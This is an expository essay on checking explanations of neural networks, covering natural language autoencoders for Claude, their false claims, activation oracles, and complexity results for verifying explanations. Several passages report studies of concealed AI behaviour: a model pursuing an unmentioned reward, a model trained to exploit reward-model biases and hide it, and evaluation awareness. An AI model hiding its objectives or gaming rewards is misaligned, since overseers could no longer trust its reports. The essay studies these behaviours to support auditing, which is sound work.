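Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that Claude had planned the rhyme.

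To test a description of Claude's activation, researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it switched to "mouse" or "house".

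The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Claude in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked for an odd number. Claude nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the difference at a single token, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. A random push had less effect. This is decent evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced Claude's choice, although the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

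In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is perhaps the most persuasive case, because the data existed independently of the verbaliser and could easily have contained no such examples.

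They also tried NLAs in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on an invented academic paper about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor won if it discovered the motive behind the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, auditors with NLAs but no training data won only 12% to 15% of the time, but auditors without NLAs won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

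### False details

The descriptions also contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements about what they describe. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model compare the descriptions' claims with the source texts. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once.

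The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, so one would expect training to favour true claims. But the difference was noisy, and it was little help in telling which claims in any one description were true.

Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and look for independent confirmation before they rely on a finding. Anyone with the original text can catch a false quotation, but a false claim about what the model intends is much harder to catch. Nobody knows whether such claims are wrong more or less often than quotations.

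### Picking out an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstructing an activation from its description does not test whether the description is true. Suppose a description claims that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and marks the model's decision to break bad news gently. The mention of apologetic words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about the decision would not make the reconstruction worse, and neither would replacing it with a false account of what the activation is for. If the claim about the decision does affect the reconstruction, it improves the score whenever it brings the reconstructed activation closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

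A false sentence can easily pass a reconstruction test. Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, the information in ten yes-or-no answers. Suppose the verbaliser and the reconstructor have learned to pair each of the 1,000 activations with a different city. The sentence "The model is thinking about Lisbon" then identifies one activation exactly, even if none of the activations has anything to do with cities.

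If only one text in the thousand is about Korean court history, a sentence that names the wrong Korean king still picks it out, so they don't need a secret code for this.

Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system, ran a test of this kind. His system's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) quotes Chalnev's view that such results mostly confirm "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Simple linear classifiers also did better than his system at sorting the same activations into categories.

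Šekrst and Geld accept that editing the descriptions changed what Claude did. But they point out that the researchers learned this by intervening on Claude and watching its output, and that a false description would have received the same reconstruction score if it led to the same activation. The experiment also doesn't show whether Claude believed that even numbers would earn a reward or only represented the instructions it had read, because the same intervention would work in both cases.

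NLA descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. These signs also became less common when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

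Šekrst and Geld seem right about the reconstruction score, but they go too far in saying that hidden objectives lack independent tests. A claim that a model secretly exploits its reward model implies particular behaviours that an auditor can look for. Claims about deception are harder to test, because a true account of a model's intentions can fail the test if the model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

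### Changing one claim at a time

A description can be wrong in only one detail, so several researchers have tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. Denamganaï took descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had another model change a single claim in each, such as "trademark" to "copyright". He then checked whether the original or the altered description brought the reconstructor closer to the real activation.

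The reconstructor preferred the original description to descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, and to versions with one claim changed 60.2% of the time. If an observer starts at even odds between the original and a changed version, the reconstructor's preference has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 and raises her confidence to about 60%. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%.

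The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to truth. A typical false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. A description of a different conversation increased it by about 24 degrees.

Denamganaï's comparison assumes that the original description is true, which is doubtful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims. If Denamganaï's changes often replaced one false claim with another, neither version was true, and 60.2% may understate the reconstructor's ability to detect true claims. His test also covers only claims about the conversation, which an observer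 could check by reading it.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) altered 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from an NLA for the same Qwen model. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. The method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, but even if it misses other claims at the same rate, the true figure is only about 7%. Paraphrasing the whole description did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend mostly on the general gist of the text.

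Dingeto also found private codes like the one with cities when he trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where he knew every fact. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser used false wording that its reconstructor had learned to rely on. A reconstructor that had not trained with that verbaliser was mostly unaffected by this wording. The released NLAs show little sign of such codes. When Denamganaï had an outside model reword their descriptions, the rewording typically did only 2.1% as much damage as describing a different conversation.

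Lek and colleagues show that a description can be both useful and mostly wrong. An AI reader given only the descriptions from the four released NLAs picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet more than three-quarters of the claims in those descriptions were unsupported or contradicted. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the passage was about somebody's real name, but listed several wrong names.

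When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that it stayed flat. The two results may not conflict, because the models were different and Lek and colleagues counted as confabulation any claim the source text did not support, including some that may have been reasonable guesses about what came next.

The strongest evidence that the score barely depends on whether an explanation is true comes from an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, which Denamganaï reports. They trained one NLA on implausible descriptions and another on ordinary ones, then trained both by reconstruction. The two NLAs scored almost the same, 0.68 and 0.70, but an AI judge found 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 7.6% of the second's. An observer could hardly have told from the scores alone which NLA to trust.

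### Making single claims checkable

Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a description that identifies the activation from the part about what the activation does. Researchers would test a sample of the claims in the second part and mark the rest as hypotheses. The reconstructor makes this fairly easy, because researchers can edit one claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is not evidence for the claim. If it does, they can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model, as in the rabbit experiment, and check whether it behaves as the claim implies.

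Lek and colleagues instead change the training. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" is informative, but the average of east and west is zero, so it doesn't help a reconstructor that must make a single guess. Their method, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the real activation and rewards the description for helping to remove it. If the noisy activation could plausibly be east or north, "east or west" rules out north.

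The new reward reduced the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted, and the descriptions remained about as useful:

| Model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims still lacked support. As Lek and colleagues acknowledge, the new reward does not require them to be true either.

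Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that others can verify chosen facts about its activations. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses some facts, such as whether a particular word appeared in the last stretch of text.
2. While the model trains, simple linear predictors try to read these facts from its activations, and the training penalizes the model when they fail. The model therefore learns to store the facts in a form that is easy to read.
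3. Afterwards, an auditor fits a new linear predictor, called a probe, and uses it to check what the verbaliser claims about those facts.

Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model. The special training caused little or no loss in the model's ability to predict text. Given one true claim and one false claim, the probe ranked the true one higher 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a model without the training. He then simulated an adversary that inserted false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The probe still ranked the claims correctly 95% of the time, while the ordinary model's probe did no better than chance.

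An auditor who uses such a probe no longer has to trust the verbaliser's prose, in which only about 44% of the reported words were correct even after the special training. But the developer has to choose the facts in advance and build them into the training, and the probe had no advantage on words outside the chosen set. The probe also shows only what an activation stores. When Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour hardly changed, so a verified claim about what a model represents may give no information about why the model acted.

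### Asking questions of an activation

NLAs describe an activation without being told what to look for. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" This helps an observer test a particular prediction, but the oracle can also use the question to guess the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

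Calibration would help an observer decide how far to trust such answers. An oracle is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers can measure this only on questions whose answers they know. As with a source's record of proofs, good results on those questions are weak evidence of calibration on harder ones, such as whether a model intends to deceive.

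Denamganaï's results rank candidate descriptions within a single conversation, so they do not provide calibration. An oracle or NLA that monitors many conversations needs one alarm threshold for all of them. He suggests setting it so that only 1% of harmless control cases trigger an alarm. He also describes a system, StateWitness, that compares the support for two opposite answers to the same question.

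### What the verbaliser could have guessed

A description may be correct without having come from the activation. The verbaliser is a language model, and its first training examples were Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking as it read a text. The verbaliser could infer the topic from the activation and then write what a model would probably think about that topic.

Some evidence suggests that this happens. Denamganaï reports a study by Millicent Li and others, which found that many tests of verbalisers can be solved from the conversation alone, and that verbalisers often report their own knowledge instead of the model's. He also cites Audrey Anurin's finding that released NLAs largely summarise their input.

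The obvious control is to give another model the conversation without the activation and count only what the verbaliser adds. Denamganaï has not yet applied this control to his own comparisons. He proposes a stricter test that leaves the conversation unchanged and alters the model's internal state, for example by pushing its activations towards a different persona. Someone who reads only the conversation cannot tell the original state from the altered one, so a verbaliser that can must be using information from the activation.

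Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did a similar experiment on evaluation awareness. They pushed Claude's activations towards or away from the state it was in when told that it was being tested, and the descriptions mentioned testing more often or less often, as expected. This held even on benchmarks where Claude itself never mentioned a test.

The auditing game seems to provide stronger evidence because its prompts did not mention the invented paper on reward models, but it does not prove that the descriptions accurately report activations. The researchers built the NLA from a copy of the audited model that had already learned about the paper, so the verbaliser may have drawn on what it learned in training. This matters little to an auditor who wants to find out what the model is hiding, since both copies learned it in the same way.

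Denamganaï reports that Karvonen and colleagues used activation oracles to recover secrets that had been trained into a model but did not appear in its conversations. This is better evidence, provided the oracles had not learned the secrets themselves.

### When several accounts pass the same test

An observer with a perfect verbaliser and unlimited time for experiments might still find that several explanations of a network pass the same tests. Researchers call an explanation identifiable if the evidence they could collect would single it out.

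A network has two inputs, each on or off, and should answer yes when exactly one is on. It calculates this in two ways and averages the results. One part starts with 1 if at least one input is on and subtracts 1 if both are. The other adds 1 if only the first input is on and 1 if only the second is. The network answers yes if the average is above ¼.

| Inputs on | Either, minus both | Only first, plus only second | Average | Answer |
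|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | no |
| First | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | yes |
| Second | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | yes |
| Both | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | no |

A common test of such an account is to keep the part of the network it describes, set everything else to zero and see whether the answers stay the same. Here they stay the same whichever part is kept, because the average is then ½ when the answer should be yes and 0 when it should be no. A researcher could therefore conclude that the network works entirely by subtraction, or entirely by looking for a single active input, and either account would pass the test despite being wrong. Removing the part that an account describes would expose the mistake, because the network would still answer correctly.

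In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found the same difficulty in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Large language models have too many parts for anyone to list every candidate. Šekrst and Geld make a related point about the substitute networks researchers build to study a model. If two mechanisms always give the same output, tests of output cannot show which one the model uses.

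A passed test is evidence against explanations that predicted a different result, but it can't distinguish between explanations that predicted the same one. The Sacramento experiment is strong evidence that Claude represents the state when it finds the capital, but it doesn't rule out a second, weaker route directly from Dallas to Austin. Similarly, when a description is enough to identify one activation out of 1,000, the observer can conclude that the description is related to the activation, but not that it is correct.

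The observer doesn't always need to choose between the accounts that remain. If two accounts agree about every input she cares about, she can use either to predict what the model will do on those inputs. Testing those predictions takes far less work than using the account to prove a bound on the model's performance.

The choice between interpretations matters when an observer wants to predict something new. The subtraction part of the small network could be checking whether some but not all inputs are on, or it could be counting the inputs that are on and checking whether there is exactly one. With two inputs, these interpretations always agree. If someone builds a three-input version on the same principle and switches two inputs on, the first interpretation predicts yes and the second predicts no. The observer could not have learned which to expect from any test of the original network.

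## What it costs to check an explanation of a neural network

Testing a few predictions cannot show that an explanation holds for every input. Researchers disagree about whether an observer can get that stronger assurance with a reasonable amount of computation. Theorists have proved that checking even a one-line explanation of a neural network can be infeasible in the worst case. Engineers can still check explanations of image classifiers in seconds on a laptop, because they check a weaker claim about small networks.

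### Sufficient reasons

Most of the proofs concern a simple kind of explanation called a sufficient reason, which is a set of input features whose values fix the model's output, whatever values the other features take.

Suppose a model answers yes when (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ is true, where each feature is 1 or 0, and all three are 1 in the input being explained. "x₃ is 1" is a sufficient reason for the yes. To check it, an observer keeps x₃ at 1, tries the four combinations of x₁ and x₂, and gets yes each time. Neither "x₁ is 1" nor "x₂ is 1" is sufficient alone, because the answer is no if the other two features are 0, but the two together are sufficient. The same yes therefore has two sufficient reasons that can't be shortened, one with a single condition and one with two.

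Suppose the model has 60 features and the explanation lists 10 of them. The observer can read the explanation in seconds, but to check it by brute force she has to try every combination of values for the other 50, which is 2⁵⁰ or about 10¹⁵ inputs. At a million inputs a second, this takes about 36 years, nearly as long as recomputing the checkers search.

An explanation of what would have changed the output takes much less work to check. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary journal that lets a machine reject papers. One author learns that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance. Another learns that the system rejected the paper for exceeding 10 pages in a font smaller than 11 point, regardless of its content. The first author can check the explanation by making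 the changes and running the system once. The second explanation is a sufficient reason, so it must hold for every paper that long in type that small.

### Why networks are harder than flow charts

Barceló and colleagues worked out how the effort grows with model size for three kinds of model. A perceptron adds up weighted features and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the features; here, no path contains the same question twice. A multilayer network passes its inputs through several layers of simple units. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

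| Model | Check a sufficient reason | Find the smallest one | Find the smallest change that flips the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | fast | fast | fast |
| Decision diagram | fast | NP-complete | fast |
| Multilayer network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

For a perceptron, a single calculation replaces the 2⁵⁰ trials. Suppose the weights are 3, 2, −1 and 1, the threshold is 3, and an explanation claims that having the first two features on is enough for a yes. With those two on, the sum is lowest when the third is on and the fourth is off, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. This still reaches the threshold, so the explanation holds for every combination of the other two features. For a decision diagram, the observer follows every branch that the fixed features leave open and checks whether any ends in a different answer. This is fast relative to the size of the diagram,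 but a diagram for 60 features can be enormous.

Neither shortcut works for multilayer networks, because they can imitate any logical circuit. The usual unit, called a ReLU, outputs its weighted total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit that calculates 1 − x turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, so it acts as NOT. A unit that calculates x₁ + x₂ − 1 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it acts as AND. Together, enough of these units can compute any logical formula. A fast method of checking sufficient reasons for every network could therefore also quickly test whether any given formula is always true, and nobody has found a fast way to do that.

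The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short proof. Checking a sufficient reason is one such problem, because a single input that changes the output refutes a false one. In the class NP, every "yes" has a short proof. A problem is complete for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the complete problems of NP or coNP.

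Most also believe that the two classes differ. If they do, some correct sufficient reasons have no short written proof that a sender could attach. Shamir's theorem implies that a sender could instead prove them correct interactively, because trying the inputs one at a time takes little memory, but the sender would generally have to do at least as much work as trying them all.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still. It means asking whether there is a set of at most 10 features such that, for every setting of the other features, the output stays the same. There are about 75 billion ways to choose 10 features out of 60, and checking each choice is itself a coNP-complete problem. Problems with this "there is … such that for every …" form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. Someone who could do any single check instantly would still have to search through the choices.

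Explaining a decision diagram is like factoring a number. The sender may struggle to find the smallest sufficient reason, but the observer can easily check that the reason sent is sufficient. With multilayer networks, finding the reason and checking it may both be hard.

Barceló and colleagues also show that, for networks whose weights have limited precision, finding the smallest edit that changes the output is harder with 36 layers than with 6. This result depends on an unproven assumption about complexity classes. They don't claim to have captured what makes a model interpretable to people, and they acknowledge that all these results concern the worst case.

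### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A worst-case result means that no fast method works on every network. It doesn't show that any particular network is hard to check, and it assumes that the observer wants certainty.

If she can accept a few exceptions, sampling is enough. She fixes the 10 features and gives the other 50 random values. If the output stays the same in 300 trials, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all combinations would change it. This takes 300 runs of the model, whether it has 60 features or 60,000. That may be enough for a loan applicant who wants to know roughly why the bank refused her. It won't protect a security filter from somebody looking for the one combination in 10¹⁵ that gets past it, because random trials will almost certainly miss that combination. Random values can also produce combinations that never occur in practice.

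Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a tolerant definition of this kind. One version identifies the features that matter across a whole dataset. For each record, they calculate what fraction of the records with the same values on the chosen features get the same prediction, then average this fraction over all records. The chosen features count as an explanation if the average reaches a given threshold, such as 95%.

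They prove that a simple procedure finds such a set with no superfluous features, and that it runs fast whenever the model does. The procedure starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the average least, until dropping any more would take the average below the chosen level. With 60 features, it computes at most 1,830 averages. It works because adding a feature never lowers the average. For a single decision, adding a feature can lower it, and Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a set with no superfluous features then becomes NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Checking that a given set reaches the level is easy in both cases, since the observer only has to count records.

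In exchange for this speed, the explanation covers only the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records and an explanation uses 10 yes-or-no features, which have 1,024 possible combinations of values. If the values were random, about 38% of the records would have a combination that no other record has. Each of these counts as perfect support because there is no matching record to disagree with it. An explanation can therefore reach the required level of support partly because the dataset is too small to contain counterexamples.

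### An audit that new facts can overturn

An explanation that holds now may fail when more information arrives. Haoyang Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, gives the example of a bank that approves a loan because the applicant has a stable income and low debt. If the bank learns of a recent default, the approval no longer stands. If it then learns of a guarantor, it approves the loan again.

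Li asks for a robust core, a set of disclosed facts after which no further disclosure can change the verdict. Stable income and low debt are not a robust core, because disclosing the default would reverse the loan approval. Adding the guarantor makes them one, because the bank then approves the loan with or without the default.

To separate reading from checking, Li first converts the model into a list of the combinations of facts that turn approval on and those that turn it off. From this list, an auditor can quickly look up the verdict, the reasons for it and the facts that would defeat each reason. Checking that a set of facts is a robust core for an approval is coNP-complete, and deciding whether one of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Refusals are easier to check because the auditor can quickly go through the possible grounds for approval and confirm that the disclosed facts would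 defeat each one.

The real cases were much easier. Li trained decision trees on standard credit, income and breast-cancer data, reduced to at most 12 yes-or-no features, and found every smallest core exactly. The median core had two to four facts, depending on the dataset and the number of features. A shortcut that adds the most useful fact at each step found a smallest core in at least 98.3% of cases.

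These audits were certain to be feasible, because 12 features allow only 4,096 records and a computer can check them all. The small size of the cores is more informative, since they could have been large. In cases Li constructed to be difficult, the core contained half of all the facts. The conversion also takes more computation as features are added. For the credit data, the list grew from 43 entries with 6 features to 185 with 8, 686 with 10 and 2,993 with 12, roughly quadrupling with every two features. Decision trees are also among the easiest models to check, and these results don't show how large the cores of a neural network would be.

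### A checker that sometimes cannot say yes

Engineers make explanations of neural networks practical to check by requiring less of them. The method in *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) searches for a set of pixels that keeps an image classifier's answer the same when the other pixels change only slightly. It replaces the network with simple formulas that are guaranteed to overestimate how far each change can push the classifier toward a different answer.

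Suppose a network reads an image as a 7, and the formulas guarantee that 7 beats every other digit by at least 2 points. They also guarantee that letting three pixels vary reduces this lead by at most 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 points respectively. If the first two vary, the lead is still at least 0.3, so the checker certifies that the explanation can leave them out. If all three vary, the estimated loss is 2.4, which exceeds the 2-point lead, so the checker cannot certify leaving out all three. But the three losses may never occur together in the real network, and then the shorter explanation is valid even though the checker cannot confirm it.

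In interactive-proof terms, the checker is sound but not complete, so the observer can rely on the result when it accepts an explanation but learns little when it rejects one.

An observer has to test input features, such as pixels, together. In the model (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ with every feature at 1, changing either x₁ or x₃ alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, but changing both makes it 0. An observer who tested x₁ and x₃ only separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

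Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, a method that uses an exact checker, on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. All the calculations ran on an Apple laptop chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the average number of features per explanation and the average time to produce one.

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s |
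| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s |

The cautious checker usually gave shorter explanations, even though VERIX+ guarantees that no single feature can be dropped from its own. Several sets of different sizes can meet that condition, as x₃ alone and x₁ with x₂ did above, and which one VERIX+ finds depends on the order in which it considers the features. Refining FAME's explanations with the exact checker removed fewer than nine features on average, so the caution did little harm on these networks.

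An observer with the network's weights could repeat all this in seconds, but she would be checking a modest claim. The guarantee covers changes of at most 0.05 per pixel for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs, and an explanation that still lists 122 pixels doesn't clarify much. The overestimates also grow as networks get deeper, and the largest network the researchers tried was a small ResNet, a type of image classifier, which is far smaller than a modern language model.

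### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Sufficient reasons describe which inputs settle the output, but not how the network computes it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses accounts of that process to reduce the computation needed for checking. The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it does work. A shorter proof then indicates greater understanding.

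The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers took one apart and found that it uses a simple method: it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number it is attending to. Measurements on the other transformers were consistent with this method.

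Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type. The second is a record of that calculation for the network in question. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure that length by counting its arithmetic operations. They devised 102 ways of constructing proofs, three of which appear below.

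| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Examine each path through the network separately | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use what the paths do | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The first proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and requires no understanding of how it works. The second uses the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so it only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes the worst case for everything it ignores. Considering so few cases makes it about four million times shorter than the first. The third also uses the account of attending and copying, and is 16 times shorter than the second.

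A proof's unexplained dimensions are the numbers it still treats as arbitrary. Someone who knows nothing about the network has to treat it as a table with 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, which is 2³⁰ or about a billion numbers. The second proof needs only about 16,000, because it examines a few small tables instead of one huge one. Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions were generally shorter, but the pattern is rough among the shortest ones. For example, a proof with about 2¹² unexplained dimensions took 2²² operations, twice as many as the third proof in the table.

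If the account were mistaken and the network did not work by attending and copying, the proof would still be valid, but it would guarantee a much lower accuracy. The observer therefore doesn't have to trust whoever analyzed the network. She can run the calculation and see what accuracy it guarantees. A high figure is evidence that the account captures something real.

The guarantees weaken quickly, however. The true error rate is about 0.08%, but the second proof shows only that it is below 4.7%, and the third that it is below 30%. A user who needs proof of 99% accuracy has to go back to trying every input. That is possible when the input is four numbers below 64, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token inputs.

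Gross and colleagues trace the main difficulty to small, unstructured errors. Parts of a network's computation look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where they all push in the worst direction at once. Suppose ten components each add an error of up to 0.1. If the errors are independent, they will usually add up to about 0.3 or less, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1. With more components, this allowance can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Two of their proofs guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy for networks that were nearly always right.

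An observer who did not insist on proof could instead draw 1,000 random inputs and check whether the network's answers were right. If they all were, she could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.3%. That is far better than the 4.7% in the second proof, and the test takes far less work. But she would learn nothing about how the network picks the largest number, and would have no guarantee against a rare failure.

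### How short an explanation can be

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use the length of the explanation itself. They borrow a principle from statistics, that the best description of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits in total. For an explanation of a network, the total has two parts:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

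The first part measures complexity and the second measures how unfaithful the explanation is. Suppose a model answers yes or no for each of 1,000 inputs, so a complete table of its answers takes 1,000 bits. A 50-bit rule that is wrong on 10 inputs needs about 10 more bits to identify each mistake, for a total of about 150 bits. A 120-bit rule with one mistake takes about 130 bits in total.

Gauderis and colleagues let the user decide how faithful an explanation must be and then look for the simplest one that qualifies, rather than adding the two parts up. A user who needs 99% of the answers to be right would choose the 50-bit rule, even though its total is higher. They also accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing power, so a rule that a mathematician can state in one word may take a page for somebody else.

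They require an explanation to describe each part of the network well enough to reconstruct what that part does, so the observer could check one part at a time. This check is exact if every reconstruction is perfect, but small errors in the reconstructions can build up across the network, which is the problem Gross and colleagues encountered.

Description length reflects the effort of stating an explanation and some of the effort of reading it, but not the effort of checking it. A sufficient reason with 10 of 60 features takes less than a line to state but may take 10¹⁵ trials to check. An observer who chose explanations only by length could end up with ones she could not test.

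In May 2026 Suzuki and Wang, in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a lower limit on the length of a completely faithful explanation. By "completely faithful" they mean that a fixed program can use the explanation to calculate the model's output probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. For an input x and an output y, the inequality is

−log Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

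Q(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x, and ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits. C(y | x), known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c is the same for every model.

It holds because anyone with a completely faithful explanation can work out the model's probabilities and use them to build a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. Identifying y in this code takes about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the codeword together are a recipe for producing y, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such recipe. The term 2 log(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

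Suppose the shortest program for a certain image takes a million bits, and a good model needs only 200,000 bits to pick the image out. Leaving the constant aside, a completely faithful explanation must take about 800,000 bits, or roughly 20,000 words of plain text. A worse model would need more bits to pick out the image, so its explanation could be shorter. Suzuki and Wang conclude that an explanation cannot be both short and completely faithful if the environment is complex and the model is good. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness.

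The inequality is weaker for text than this conclusion suggests. A program can always produce an answer by printing it, so C(y | x) is never much more than the length of the answer. For an answer of 3,000 characters, the inequality therefore doesn't rule out an explanation of about 3,000 characters, though such an explanation may not exist. The limit on explanations of the whole model has the same weakness, since Suzuki and Wang derive it from the limit for single inputs. The inequality also allows short explanations where outputs are complex only because they are random. For example, a perfect model of coin tosses has a very short explanation.

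The inequality doesn't apply to partial explanations, because nobody could use them to reconstruct the model's output. "The model represents Texas on its way to Austin", for example, doesn't determine the probability of every possible answer. Suzuki and Wang say that limits on partly faithful explanations remain to be worked out. They see their result as support for explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use, and they want AI governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

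They also leave out computing time. A perfect checkers program has a completely faithful one-sentence explanation: it always chooses a move that gives the best result under perfect play. Under Kolmogorov complexity, this is a short description however long the moves take to work out. The observer with the pencil can read it but could never check it, so she may be unable to check even an explanation that easily satisfies the inequality.

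### The measured price of a checkable answer

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured what a developer would give up by demanding explanations that a user can check, which theorems about worst cases don't show. It used the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

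Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, attempted the puzzles in two ways. It either produced the answer directly or had to write a program that turned each input grid into the right output. Anyone can run the program on the worked examples to check whether it reproduces their outputs. The program also calculates the submitted answer, so it accurately describes how that answer was produced, though not how the model came up with the program.

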